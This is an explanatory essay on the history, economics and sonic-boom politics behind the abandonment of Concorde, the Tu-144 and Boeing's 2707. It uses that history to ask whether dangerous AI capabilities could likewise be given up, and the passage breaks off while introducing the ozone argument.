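# Why supersonic airliners were abandoned, and whether dangerous AI capabilities could be

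## What was supersonic transport, and what does it mean to abandon a capability?

A supersonic transport (SST) is a civil airliner that cruises faster than sound. Engineers express its speed as a Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the local speed of sound, so Mach 2 is twice the speed of sound. Governments backed three SST programmes in the 1960s and 1970s. Britain and France built Concorde, the Soviet Union built the Tupolev Tu-144, and the United States paid Boeing to develop the 2707. Concorde and the Tu-144 carried passengers, but the 2707 never flew. British Airways flew the last Concorde service on 24 October 2003, and no airline has sold seats on a supersonic flight since.

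Airlines usually replace a retired aircraft with a better one, but after Concorde, the fastest airliners left in service flew at about the speed of the first Boeing jets of the 1950s. That history bears on whether people could also give up an artificial intelligence (AI) capability that works but is dangerous. Much depends on what "giving up" means, because supersonic flight ended only in some respects and only for some people.

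### The three programmes

A pilot first flew faster than sound in 1947, and by the mid-1950s air forces had fighters that could do it. An airliner looked like the next step. A British government committee began to study one in 1956, and on 29 November 1962 Britain and France signed a treaty to build what became Concorde. Both would have preferred an American partner, but the US government wanted a more ambitious aircraft, as Bugos found in *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (1976), a study for the US government's energy research agency. At around Mach 2, friction with the air heats an aluminium airframe close to the highest temperature the metal can withstand. The Europeans chose to stay at that limit, while the Americans planned a titanium aircraft that would exceed it, flying at 1,800 miles an hour and seating 298 people, against 112 in Concorde.

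International rivalry set the pace of supersonic transport (SST) development. On 4 June 1963 Pan American, then a leading US airline, disclosed that it had taken options on six Concordes. The next day President Kennedy committed the United States to an SST, promising an aircraft "superior to that being built in any other country in the world", according to TIME's *Aviation*, a news report from the following week. The Soviet air ministry started work on the Tu-144 that July. US officials disagreed about whether the race was worth running, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the programme quotes both sides. Najeeb Halaby, who headed the FAA, the US aviation regulator, warned that without an SST the country would "lose prestige in the eyes of the world". George Kennan, then ambassador to Yugoslavia, cabled that getting to Paris in two hours instead of six was a "matter of supreme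 unimportance".

The Soviet team flew first, on 31 December 1968, and Concorde followed on 2 March 1969. Boeing was well behind by then, although it had kept a separate SST project going since January 1958, according to *The United States Supersonic Transport* (1968), a progress report. The US government had picked Boeing over Lockheed at the end of 1966, largely for a wing that would swing outwards for landing and fold back for fast flight. In October 1968 Boeing gave up that wing as unworkable and started again with a fixed one. Congress cut off the money in March 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype. *Museum Takes Delivery of a Big Piece of Boeing History*, from the Museum of Flight in Seattle, describes a surviving piece of the project, the 85-foot nose of a full-scale mock-up.

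Concorde entered service on 21 January 1976 with British Airways and Air France, which flew seven aircraft each. It crossed from London to New York in a little under three and a half hours, compared with about eight for an ordinary jet. British Airways' *Celebrating Concorde* gives the airline's total as just under 50,000 flights and more than 2.5 million passengers. The Tu-144 flew far less. It carried mail and freight from December 1975 and passengers from November 1977, between Moscow and Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan, and passenger service had ended by mid-1978. NASA's *The Tu-144LL* (2002) lists 102 passenger flights; other counts give 102 commercial flights of all kinds, only 55 of them with passengers. British Airways' Concordes averaged more than 102 flights a month.

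The three programmes are evidence for different things. Profitability aside, Concorde showed that airlines could fly about a hundred people at a time across an ocean at Mach 2, on a timetable, for 27 years. The Tu-144 showed that a second team could put passengers in a Mach 2 aircraft, but it is poor evidence that the team could run a dependable service. The 2707 demonstrated neither supersonic passenger flight nor a regular service. Bugos judged that when Boeing won the competition nobody knew enough to analyse the proposed aircraft properly, and that the contractors' designs rested partly on "optimistic extrapolations rather than hard data".

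"Proven capability" is therefore a fair description of supersonic passenger flight as a field, but not of the American aircraft. Britain, France and the Soviet Union gave up aircraft that worked, while the United States gave up one that was only predicted to work. People who cite the SST as a technology that humanity abandoned tend to treat these cases as the same. The difference matters because it is presumably easier to stop funding something that might work than to give up something that does.

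### Five things that can stop

Abandoning a capability means that people stop developing, selling or using something they know works. They can abandon at least five things: knowledge of the capability, its development, its production, its deployment, or a particular use of it.

Knowledge, meaning the understanding of how to do something, was never lost in the case of supersonic airliners. In the 1990s NASA, Boeing and Tupolev converted the last Tu-144 built into a flying laboratory. The aircraft dated from 1981 and had flown for less than 83 hours. Tupolev fitted it with engines from a production line for the Tu-160, a Soviet bomber. It made 19 research flights between June 1996 and February 1998, and about seven more by April 1999. Eighteen years after the last Tu-144 passenger flight, the firm that designed the aircraft could still rebuild one and extend its range.

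Development, meaning work on new or better versions, declined after 1971 but never quite ended. The Tu-144 flights were part of a NASA programme for a second-generation airliner with 300 seats, and in 2002 NASA described work on such an aircraft as "on hold". Development has since picked up again. NASA's X-59 research aircraft flew faster than sound for the first time on 5 June 2026, according to NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026).

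Production means making more copies, and deployment means using them. The two can end at different times, and they ended in opposite orders for the two supersonic airliners. Britain and France closed the Concorde assembly lines in 1979, but airlines flew the existing aircraft for another 24 years. The Soviet factory kept making Tu-144s until 1983, five years after they stopped carrying passengers.

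The SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft that routinely flew above Mach 3, shows how final an end to production can be. *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier*, a magazine history in Invention & Technology, describes how Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, proposed late in 1966 to scrap the aircraft's tooling. Kelly Johnson, who had led the design, fought the plan for three years, arguing that any chance of a bomber or interceptor based on the aircraft would be "gone forever". He lost, and by early 1970 workers had cut up the large jigs, the frames that hold an aircraft's parts in place during assembly. The scrap sold for seven and a half cents a pound. The Air Force still had its SR-71s, and Lockheed's engineers still knew how they had built them, but with the tooling gone they could not make another without starting over.

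Finally, a particular use can stop while everything else continues. The clearest example is US law, which has generally banned civil supersonic flight over the United States since 1973, with special authorizations for testing (FAA, 2021). Concorde served New York and Washington for decades under that ban by flying supersonically only over the ocean. The Soviet Union was less restrictive at the time, and according to Bugos, the Tu-144 could fly supersonically over some parts of the country. The US ban may end soon, since the FAA (2026) has proposed repealing it.

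### Who stopped, for how long, and whether by choice

The American rule, as it stood in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), prohibited anyone from flying a "civil aircraft" above Mach 1 without authorization. It did not apply to military aircraft, and air forces never gave up supersonic flight. In June 2023, the US Air Force sent F-16 fighters after a small private Cessna whose pilot had stopped responding. One of them broke the sound barrier on the way, as Cohen reported in *When are jets allowed to go ‘boom,’ AKA, break the sound barrier?* (2023). Three more had permission to do the same.

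The armed forces gave up routine flight at the highest supersonic speeds but kept the rest, while airlines gave up all of it. In 1959 the White House cancelled a planned fleet of 62 B-70 bombers, which were to cruise at Mach 3, and kept only prototype work. McNamara later refused to buy a Mach 3 interceptor that had already shot down a target drone from 120 miles away. Invention & Technology puts the practical top speed of military aircraft since then at around Mach 2.5. It is therefore true that airlines stopped carrying passengers at supersonic speed, but false that the world abandoned supersonic flight. Most of the trouble with the analogy to AI comes from the difference between those two claims.

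An abandonment can also last a long time without being permanent. Passengers have had no supersonic service for 23 years, and the American ban on supersonic flight over land has lasted 53. Both periods are long by the standards of a business plan or a political career.

Restraint is a deliberate decision, by one actor or several together, not to develop or deploy a technology. An airline that drops a route because too few people buy tickets has abandoned the route without exercising restraint, but a government that bans a service people would pay for has exercised it. Passengers lose the service either way. The airline's decision lasts only until the route looks profitable, while the government's ban lasts until the law changes and applies only within its jurisdiction.

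### The same distinctions for AI

A current AI model is a computer program that developers train on very large amounts of text, computer code and other data, instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output becomes useful. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general ability of its time.

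A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Most companies that build frontier models keep the weights on their own machines and sell access over the internet, while developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights.

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. One example is cyberattack, or breaking into other people's computers and networks. Another is codebreaking, or finding weaknesses in the encryption that protects messages, bank transfers and state secrets. A model might also give someone the expert help they need to make a biological weapon. Automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors, is a less direct danger. It could speed up the development of all the others and leave people less time to respond.

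Suppose a company has a model that is very good at cyberattacks. The knowledge behind the model would be about as hard to remove as the knowledge behind Concorde, because it includes published research on software flaws, training methods, and the expertise of people who can change employers. The company could stop development, in the sense of not training its next model on hacking tasks. But this might achieve less than it seems to, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing or repairing programs, and the company will want its next model to be a better programmer.

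The comparison with aircraft is weakest for production. Building another airliner takes a factory, and workers can cut up the jigs, whereas copying a model takes only a file transfer. Running many copies at once still takes a great deal of compute, which a government or company could restrict, but compute is more like the fuel than the assembly line. A model's weights also combine two things that were separate in aviation, the results of the development work and the finished machine.

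A company can control deployment for as long as it alone holds the weights. It can keep the model to itself, give access only to people who defend networks, or withdraw the model after a bad incident. The law can also ban a particular use, much like the rule for civil aircraft. For example, it can forbid breaking into a stranger's network but permit a bank to test its own. Both uses require the same skill from the model, so such a ban works only if someone can tell them apart.

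Who stops, and for how long, matters at least as much with AI as it did with aircraft. One company might withhold its model for six months so that software makers can repair the flaws it has found, while a rival carries on and an intelligence service never considers stopping. It also matters whether the capability already exists. Deciding not to train a better hacking model is like cancelling the 2707, because it gives up something nobody has yet seen work. Withdrawing a model that has already broken into test networks is closer to retiring Concorde, but British Airways knew where all seven of its aircraft were. A developer that has published its model's weights doesn't know where all the copies are, and can end only its own deployment.

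## Why did supersonic airliners lose money?

The British and French governments never recovered what they spent on Concorde. British Airways and Air France also lost money on their Concordes at first. They had paid far less for the aircraft than it cost to build, but they still made a loss on it in nearly every one of the first five years of service. Much of the loss came from the physics of flying at Mach 2.

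### One aircraft for two speeds

An aircraft in level flight needs enough thrust to match its drag. Engineers therefore judge a design partly by its lift-to-drag ratio, the weight its wings can hold up for each pound of drag. According to *Concorde An Engineering Failure*, a critique of the design, the ratio at Mach 2 is about half that of an ordinary jet, so the engines have to produce about twice the thrust for the same weight. Much of the extra drag comes from shock waves, which the aircraft burns fuel to produce throughout its supersonic cruise.

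A thin, dart-like shape with short wings keeps the shock waves weak, but short wings give little lift at the low speeds needed for takeoff and landing. Concorde's designers chose a slender delta, a long, narrow triangular wing with sharp front edges. When the pilot raised the nose steeply, air curled over those edges into vortices, and the low pressure inside them helped hold the aircraft up, so it could land at a normal airport. But flying nose-high creates a lot of drag, so Concorde burned fuel quickly at low speed.

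The engines involved a similar compromise. The Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970, had turbofans, whose large front fans push a lot of air backwards at moderate speed. This produces thrust efficiently and fairly quietly below the speed of sound, but at Mach 2 such wide engines would have caused too much drag. Concorde had turbojets, which are narrower and push out less air at much higher speed. They worked well in supersonic cruise but badly at other stages of the flight. To take off, Concorde also needed afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust.

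All that fuel left little room for passengers. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002), the record of a 1998 seminar of people who had worked on the aircraft, gives its take-off weight as 400,000 pounds. Half of that was fuel, and only 25,000 pounds, or 6 per cent, was payload (passengers, baggage and freight). Payload made up about 20 per cent of a 747's take-off weight. Concorde therefore weighed 16 pounds at take-off for each pound of payload, and the 747 about five. Combined with the doubled drag, this suggests that Concorde used roughly six times as much fuel per pound of payload as the 747.

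The gap in fuel use per passenger was smaller, partly because turbojets are more efficient at high speed and partly because the 747 carried more freight. Goebel (2025), in *The Rise & Fall Of The SST*, puts Concorde's fuel use per passenger at 3.5 times the 747's. With every seat full, Concorde got 15.8 passenger-miles per gallon and the 747 got 46.4, a ratio of about three.

Such a small payload also left no margin for error. With 2 per cent less range, Concorde could not have crossed the Atlantic. Nick Gardner, who worked in the British government's Concorde office from 1964 to 1974, told the seminar how added weight led to more weight. A heavier aircraft needed bigger wheels, which no longer fitted inside the wing, so the designers added a bulge. The bulge increased drag, so the aircraft needed more fuel and a heavier structure to carry it, which meant even bigger wheels. Weight growth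 forced at least two complete redesigns, each with more expensive materials and methods. Production cost about four times what the planners had expected.

### The cost of a seat

Concorde cost roughly twice as much to operate as a 747 and had about a quarter of the seats. The difference in cost per seat depends on whether "twice as much" means per Atlantic crossing or per hour in the air. If it means per crossing, a Concorde seat cost about eight times as much as a 747 seat. If it means per hour, a Concorde seat cost about four times as much, because Concorde crossed in about half the time and so cost about the same per crossing as a 747.

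The fuel figures fit the hourly reading much better. If Concorde burned 3.5 times as much fuel per passenger as a 747 and had a quarter of the seats, it burned slightly less fuel per crossing but twice as much per hour. Concorde also needed more maintenance, so four times may be a little low, but eight is probably much too high.

Even with a cost four times higher, supersonic airliners could have made money if enough passengers had been willing to pay the higher fare. Some passengers already paid several times the economy fare for a better seat, and some would pay it to save four hours. But most people turned out to prefer the 747's slower, cheaper journey. Sir Philip Jones, who ran the programme for the British government in the early 1970s, told the seminar that engineers in both countries had assumed that everybody "will always pay for speed".

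### Forecasts and orders

In 1959 the British committee that recommended building a supersonic airliner expected development to cost £75 million to £95 million and airlines to buy 150 to 500 aircraft. Gardner could not recall any economists on the committee, and said that no later economic appraisal had shown any chance of recovering the development cost.

By 1962, when Britain and France signed their treaty, the estimate had risen to between £150 million and £170 million. The final development cost was £1,126 million, according to a parliamentary question in Hansard (1982), the official record of the British Parliament. The whole programme cost the two governments over £1,700 million, according to Owen, and the British share was about £880 million. Inflation and a devaluation of the pound explain part of the rise, and other European aerospace projects of the time also ran far over budget.

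Peter Champion, an administrator at the British Aircraft Corporation (BAC), foresaw much of this in 1967. He wrote a paper comparing Concorde with earlier projects and predicted that the aircraft would weigh 400,000 pounds. The managing director told him to tear the paper up. Champion later told the seminar that the actual weight was 405,000 pounds and that his cost estimates were also much closer to the outcome than any others he knew of.

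Sixteen airlines had taken 74 "options" on Concorde by May 1967, but these only reserved places in the delivery queue, and Sir George Edwards of BAC called them "phoney orders". Airlines took them largely because their competitors had. Pan American gave up its options in January 1973. Goebel writes that it had studied flights from San Francisco to Tokyo and found that Concorde would have to refuel at Honolulu and Wake Island. A 747 could fly the route nonstop and arrive sooner.

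Other airlines followed, and by then the sonic boom had ruled out most overland routes. Only the British and French state airlines placed firm orders, for a total of nine aircraft. The manufacturers built 16 production aircraft, and 14 entered airline service. The airlines paid almost nothing for the last five of these.

By the end of June 1973, 12 of the 16 foreign airlines that ever held options on Concorde had given them up. The oil shock didn't begin until that October, so rising fuel prices can't explain why Concorde failed to sell, although Goebel considers them the worst of its problems. They did make it more expensive to fly, and they probably removed any chance that those airlines would come back.

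In 1979 the two governments gave up looking for buyers, and the manufacturers destroyed the tooling. Engineers had sketched a Concorde B with more range and a quieter take-off, but nobody built it. It would still have burned far more fuel than a 747.

### Why Britain and France carried on

The UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963), the treaty behind Concorde, has seven short articles. They commit Britain and France to share the work, spending and sales proceeds equally, but include nothing about how either country could withdraw. A minister confirmed in Hansard (1973) that there was no break clause. The treaty also has no clause setting heavy penalties for cancellation, though some popular accounts describe one. The legal risk of cancelling came from the general law on breaking treaties.

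The clause seems to have been left out deliberately. Christopher Benjamin, a private secretary in the aviation ministry, asked about it to Peter Thorneycroft, who had done most of the negotiating as minister. Thorneycroft replied that nobody could start something so large with the French while assuming it would be stopped. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, had heard from colleagues that the British left the clause out because they expected the French to back out.

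Britain's new Labour government announced a review of the project in October 1964, intending to cancel. Its law officers advised that France could sue at the international court in The Hague and would probably win about £200 million. Denza, who had researched the precedents, explained at the seminar that Britain would have had to compensate France for its losses. Britain would then have paid half the bill for an aircraft credited entirely to France. *A Treaty too Far*, a history of the negotiations, records the argument that cancelling was likely to cost more than continuing. The government dropped its plan to cancel in January 1965.

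It is unclear whether France would have sued. Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister at the time, later received "very high-level" hints that the French had been about to give in, and thought a confidential approach could have led to "a quiet funeral". But Handel Davies, who knew the French officials well, was sure they would have gone to court.

Prestige had mattered from the start. According to Sir Peter Baldwin of the Cabinet secretariat, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan settled the Cabinet's 1962 discussion of the project by saying "I am not going to allow De Gaulle to do it alone". Britain also hoped that a joint aircraft would help it enter the European Common Market. France wanted an advanced aerospace industry that didn't depend on the Americans.

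These motives remained after the legal obstacle to stopping, or at least the worst of it, was gone. In 1968 the two governments had agreed that they could stop together if there was a "fundamental change" of circumstances. By early 1974 a joint committee of officials had found that this change had happened, because the market had virtually disappeared. That July the British prime minister and the French president met and agreed in 15 minutes to finish 16 aircraft anyway, as a matter of honour.

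People commit the sunk-cost fallacy, also called the Concorde fallacy, when they continue a losing project because of what they have already spent on it. That money is gone whether or not they continue, so only future costs and benefits should count.

The name "Concorde fallacy" is a little unfair to the British ministers of the 1960s. Jones recalled that they reviewed the project every three to six months and would have left if they could. Continuing isn't a fallacy if stopping costs as much. Prestige was also a future benefit, though hard to price. The more obvious mistake was signing a treaty that made it so hard to avoid spending billions of pounds (in today's money) later.

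Fear of criticism also played a part in the political calculation. Jenkins worried that opponents would bring up the £200 million in every later argument about public spending, while nobody would notice the money saved by not building the aircraft. By 1981 a House of Commons committee had concluded that the project "had acquired a life of its own and was out of control".

### How British Airways came to report a profit

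British Airways lost £30.5 million on Concorde between January 1976 and March 1979, according to Hansard (1980), partly because the aircraft spent most of their time on the ground. An airline pays for an aircraft, its spare parts and its specialist staff whether or not it flies, so it needs to spread those costs over many flying hours. Supporters of supersonic airliners had expected speed to help, since a faster aircraft can make more trips in a day. British Airways planned to fly each Concorde 7.5 hours a day but flew it only 2.6. Restrictions on night flights at New York and a shortage of other destinations contributed to the shortfall. About twenty years after Concorde entered service, a letter in Flight International quoted the magazine's figure of 900 to 1,100 hours a year for each aircraft, a quarter or less of what a 747 flew.

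London to New York was the only route that made money. A speaker in the House of Lords expected it to make a profit of over £4 million while the Concorde operation as a whole lost about £6 million (Hansard, 1981).

The accounts improved partly because the government let British Airways write off the purchase cost in February 1979, so the airline no longer had to charge a share of it against each year's revenue. In return, the government was to receive 80 per cent of any future surplus. According to figures a minister gave in Hansard, a forecast five-year surplus of £15 million would have been a loss of £65 million under the airline's normal accounting rules, and a forecast surplus of £70 million would have been a loss of £10 million. Both pairs of figures imply that the aircraft and spares would have added £80 million in costs over the five years.

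British Airways also ran the aircraft better. It dropped unprofitable routes, raised fares, cut overheads and sold charter flights. By March 1982 it was claiming a profit, as a minister noted in Hansard (1982). In 1984 it paid the government £16.5 million for the stock of spares, took over the government's support costs and kept any surplus. A critic in FlightGlobal put the profit down to the write-off and to "gimmicks" such as champagne trips around the Bay of Biscay.

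Passengers paid more than it cost to keep Concorde flying, but that profit excludes the write-off, the support costs before 1984 and the whole cost of development. A minister said in Hansard (1980) that the government had never paid British Airways an operating subsidy for Concorde, but that statement also leaves out these costs.

At the seminar, W. D. Lowe, a Concorde captain and manager at British Airways, disputed the claim that the airline got its aircraft free. He said it had paid £160 million for the first five, and that its returns by 1998 probably justified a price of about £35 million each. At that price, all 14 aircraft would have brought in £490 million, which is less than half the development cost, and that money would also have had to cover building them.

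It still made sense for British Airways to keep flying Concorde as long as the aircraft earned more than they cost to run, because they had already been built and nobody else wanted to buy them. A manufacturer considering a successor would have needed to recover the whole cost of the programme, which on Concorde's record it could not do.

### The end of both services

The Soviet Union gave up much sooner. The Tu-144 needed its afterburners throughout supersonic cruise, which limited the early version to about 1,600 miles, compared with over 4,000 for Concorde. Better engines later doubled the range. The air-conditioning was so loud that passengers passed notes to each other. One Tu-144 broke up at the Paris Air Show in 1973, killing 14 people, and passenger flights stopped soon after another crashed in May 1978. Aeroflot, the state airline, formally dropped the aircraft in 1983, and its director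 of operations later said it had become too expensive to run. The crashes make it hard to say how much cost alone contributed, but Aeroflot didn't think the service was worth paying for even though it had no shareholders and didn't have to make a profit.

Airlines retired Concorde after a long decline in demand and a sudden rise in costs. On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a strip of metal, which burst a tyre. A piece of the tyre struck the wing and ruptured a fuel tank, and the crash killed all 109 people on board and four on the ground. Both airlines modified their aircraft and resumed flights in November 2001, but the September 11 attacks and a weak economy had cut demand for expensive seats. Air France stopped flying Concorde on 31 May 2003. British Airways would then have had to pay for the manufacturers' support alone, nearly doubling its bill for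 maintenance and spares, and it retired its own fleet that October.

The aviation trade publication AIN (2003) noted that the aircraft were not worn out. British Airways had expected the airframes to last until at least 2006, and perhaps until 2012.

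## How did sonic booms and other environmental harms lead to restrictions?

In 1969, the British Aircraft Corporation still thought it far too pessimistic to assume that supersonic airliners would fly only over oceans and empty country. Less than four years later, the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, and several other countries were moving toward similar bans. The main reason was the sonic boom, the pressure jump that people on the ground hear when a supersonic aircraft's shock waves pass. Opponents also worried about airport noise and damage to the ozone layer.

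### Why the boom follows the aircraft

A moving aircraft disturbs the air around it, and the disturbances spread at the speed of sound. Below Mach 1 they travel ahead of the aircraft, but above Mach 1 the aircraft outruns them and they merge into shock waves that trail behind it in a cone, like the bow wave of a boat. Where the cone meets the ground, the air pressure jumps, falls below normal and jumps back again. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Sonic Boom* (2024) compares the noise to the first crack of thunder, without the rumble. If the two jumps are at least a tenth of a second apart, people hear a double bang.

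An aircraft produces a sonic boom for as long as it stays supersonic, not only when it breaks the sound barrier. The cone travels with the aircraft, so everyone along the route hears the boom in turn, though the passengers do not. NASA's *Quieting the Boom*, a history of research on the problem, says the "carpet" of ground exposed to the boom is roughly a mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude. Boeing's final design was meant to cruise at 64,000 feet, which implies a carpet about 64 miles wide. Over 2,000 miles of supersonic flight, the boom would have covered about 128,000 square miles, an area larger than New Mexico.

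Engineers measure a boom by its overpressure, the rise in air pressure it causes, in pounds per square foot (psf). Normal air pressure at sea level is 2,116 psf, so a 2 psf boom adds only about a tenth of one per cent, but people notice it because it is so sudden. In a fact sheet, NASA expects some public reaction to booms between 1.5 and 2 psf, and rare minor damage to buildings from booms between 2 and 5 psf.

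Flying a little slower doesn't help much. In a 1959 test, overpressure barely changed between Mach 1.4 and Mach 2. The aircraft's size, weight and altitude matter more, which made the boom harder to reduce for an airliner with 300 seats. Climbing higher weakens the boom but widens the strip of ground it reaches. Weather can also concentrate the shock waves in some places and scatter them in others, so engineers could predict the average boom much better than the boom at a particular house.

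### St. Louis and Oklahoma City

The US government wanted to know whether people would put up with sonic booms every day. It first tested this in St. Louis, where the Air Force made about 150 booms between July 1961 and April 1962, some of them stronger than 3 psf. Interviewers visited about 1,000 households twice. In *Effects of Sonic Boom on People*, Nixon and Borsky (1966) reported that the booms had interfered with everyday life for about 90 per cent of those interviewed and annoyed about 35 per cent. Ninety-three per cent had felt the house shake, and 42 per cent had lost sleep. Fewer than 1 per cent had filed a formal complaint.

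Engineers inspected about 165 reports of damage from a series of closely measured flights. They judged about 35 per cent obviously false and about 20 per cent possibly valid. The rest were doubtful, because old plaster or a settling building could have caused the cracks. The Air Force paid $58,648 for 825 claims from the whole programme.

The test over Oklahoma City followed a schedule much more like an airline's. From 3 February to 30 July 1964, military aircraft flew over the city up to eight times a day, in the morning and early afternoon, and made 1,253 booms. The planners scheduled booms of 1.5 psf for most of the test, which was the limit set for the American SST in cruise, and 2 psf towards the end, which was the limit while it accelerated through the speed of sound. The booms on the ground were usually weaker than planned.

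Interviewers from the National Opinion Research Center, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned almost 3,000 adults three times. They presented the interview as a general survey about life in the area, although most residents already knew about the tests. Borsky (1965), in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*, gave these results:

| Period in 1964 | Median overpressure near the flight path | More than a little annoyed | Could accept eight booms a day indefinitely |
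|---|---|---|---|
| February to April | 1.13 psf | 37% | 91% |
| April to June | 1.23 psf | 44% | 81% |
| June to July | 1.60 psf | 56% | 73% |

By the end, 27 per cent said they could not learn to live with the booms. The last row is the most relevant to an airliner, because the typical boom reached the strength planned for the SST in cruise only in those weeks. The first row shows that even booms well below 1.5 psf seriously annoyed more than a third of people.

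Borsky thought annoyance rose mostly because the booms grew stronger, rather than because people grew tired of them. He compared groups who lived at different distances from the flight path and so heard booms of about the same strength in different months. In the first period, 38 per cent of the nearest group were seriously annoyed, compared with 37 per cent of the middle group in the second and 36 per cent of the farthest group in the third. If people had been growing tired of the booms, the later figures should have been higher.

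Gordon Bain of the FAA and John Dunning, who chaired a scientific committee on the boom, were less sure. In a commentary printed with the survey, they noted that the Air Force had lowered the scheduled overpressure for part of July with no visible effect on public reaction. The Air Force had also brought in a fighter with an especially sharp boom, and local opponents had begun to organise.

The FAA's complaint centre recorded about 12,400 calls, and residents filed 4,530 damage claims. Only about one in 12 seriously annoyed residents had called, and 70 per cent of those interviewed didn't know where to complain. About 40 per cent of those interviewed believed the booms had damaged their homes, but engineers found nothing worse than hairline cracks in the paint of the test houses the FAA rented and fitted with instruments. The FAA rejected the great majority of claims, and its handling of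 them helped turn Senator Mike Monroney of Oklahoma, an early supporter of the SST, against the project.

### Two readings of one survey

Supporters of the SST could quote the survey's summary, which said "the overwhelming majority felt they could learn to live with" the booms. They could also hope to persuade some of the rest. Among people who thought both the SST and the local booms were necessary, only 25 per cent were seriously annoyed at the end, compared with 76 per cent of those who thought neither was. Borsky suggested that if more people could be convinced that both were necessary, total annoyance would fall close to the lower figure.

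That inference is weak, because hating the booms could also have led people to decide that nobody needed them. Among those who thought the country absolutely had to have an SST, the share who accepted that Oklahoma City had to have booms fell from about three-quarters to 55 per cent as the booms grew stronger. An information campaign would have had to reverse that decline while the booms continued.

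Critics quoted the 27 per cent and also objected that the test had included no night flights. *The Tyranny of Noise*, a book on noise pollution, quotes an assessment that studies had not considered infants, sleeping children or hospital patients. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, objected that the test had used average booms, although about 1 per cent of booms would be twice as strong. In a letter to *Physics Today*, he estimated that 150 SSTs would expose Americans to five billion booms a day, counting each boom once for every person under it, with 50 million of them at double strength.

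Five billion a day comes to about 25 for every American at the time, three times the number in Oklahoma City. Each aircraft would have had to cross the country about four times a day to produce that many. Airlines probably couldn't have scheduled so many flights, but even a quarter of Shurcliff's figure would have made booms a daily event for most people.

The 27 per cent figure could be too high or too low. It leaves out the 29 per cent of respondents who thought it improper to complain even when annoyed. They reported less annoyance than others, so including them would probably have lowered the figure. But nearly a third of residents had personal or family ties to aviation, and by the last interview almost everyone knew the booms would stop in July. A typical American city facing permanent booms, some at night, would probably have been less tolerant.

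The argument continued long after the overland ban. Fifty years later, Eli Dourado stressed that 73 per cent could live with the booms, while about 3 per cent objected strongly enough to file complaints. However, complaints are a poor measure of opposition when most people don't know where to send them. Bain and Dunning had asked in 1965 how large a majority the government would need before it could call the booms acceptable, a question no survey could settle. Even if only a quarter of the population objected, that would be a very large number of people to wake or startle several times a day for somebody else's benefit.

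The government never ran another test on that scale. It dropped plans for a long series of tests, including night flights, over a different city after the public and political reaction to the first two.

### The campaigns

Organised opposition began with Bo Lundberg, an engineer who directed Sweden's aeronautical research institute and argued from the early 1960s that the public would not accept sonic booms. *The Great Boomdoggle*, a historian's study of the American campaign, treats Lundberg's work as the campaign's first phase, Shurcliff's as the second and a national coalition as the third.

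Lundberg's arguments reached British readers through a newspaper article in 1963. Richard Wiggs, a schoolteacher, wrote to the same paper asking for support, received 80 letters in a day and soon gave up teaching. In 1966 he founded the Anti-Concorde Project, which bought newspaper advertisements arguing against the aircraft and asking for donations to fund more. In July 1967 the British government flew fighters over southern England to test public reaction to sonic booms, and a newspaper survey found that the booms had frightened, startled or annoyed nearly two-thirds of people in Bristol.

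Shurcliff started the Citizens' League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967 with John Edsall, a Harvard colleague who had been writing to Wiggs. It had nine members, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Protest Blossoms as Sonic Booms*, published about six months later. By then a clipping service was sending Shurcliff almost 20 press items a day, nearly all favourable.

Shurcliff also used his opponents' mistakes. Transportation Secretary Alan Boyd suggested that SSTs could fly below the speed of sound over the crowded eastern states and go supersonic from Chicago to California. This would have exposed fewer people to the boom, but it also made clear to people in the West that they had been chosen to hear it. According to the Harvard Crimson, Shurcliff immediately wrote to western politicians, pointing out how little the planners cared about the West's peace and quiet.

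On 31 May 1968, an F-105 fighter broke the sound barrier 50 feet above the Air Force Academy in Colorado, shattering 200 windows and injuring a dozen people. A week later, The New York Times used the accident in an editorial against sonic booms. The accident was nearly worthless as evidence about an airliner at 60,000 feet, but it gave readers a vivid idea of what a shock wave could do.

Larger organisations then joined. Friends of the Earth, a conservation group founded in 1969, made the SST its first major target, according to American Heritage. In March 1970 Kenneth Greif, a wealthy man from Baltimore, brought the Sierra Club, the National Wildlife Federation, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups together in the Coalition Against the SST. That April, police at Boston's Logan Airport arrested 12 people who had climbed into coffins to protest against the aircraft's noise and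 pollution. The coalition took the dispute to Congress, where others opposed the SST's subsidy for quite different reasons.

### Why this harm mobilised people

Sonic booms were easier to notice and trace than most pollution. People couldn't avoid them without moving house, and closing a window did little because the boom shook the building. In St. Louis, people found booms less acceptable indoors than outdoors. When interviewers in six other cities asked people in 1967 to describe the booms from a list of 15 adjectives, "startling" was by far the most common choice.

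The harm from sonic booms was also local, whereas each taxpayer's share of the SST subsidy was too small to notice. Residents could show their neighbours a cracked ceiling, and it didn't much matter that engineers usually blamed the plaster. In Oklahoma City, 86 per cent of the people who complained believed the booms had damaged their homes, compared with about 40 per cent of residents overall.

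Air Force jets had been making booms over American cities for years, and many people accepted them as part of the country's defence. Nixon and Borsky found that people in St. Louis were more willing to tolerate booms from military aircraft than from commercial ones, and only a quarter thought a supersonic airliner was very important. Most people under the flight path would never have bought a ticket, so they would have put up with the noise to save richer people a few hours.

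Most people annoyed by the booms did not become activists. Fewer than one in 20 of those interviewed in Oklahoma City ever called the FAA. But Shurcliff and Wiggs did not need a mass membership, because people who had heard the booms understood the problem without a technical explanation.

### The ozone argument

Unlike sonic booms, damage to the ozone layer would be invisible and global, and even specialists disagreed about its size. Supersonic airliners would cruise in the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Rain doesn't wash exhaust out of the stratosphere, so it can remain there for a year or more.

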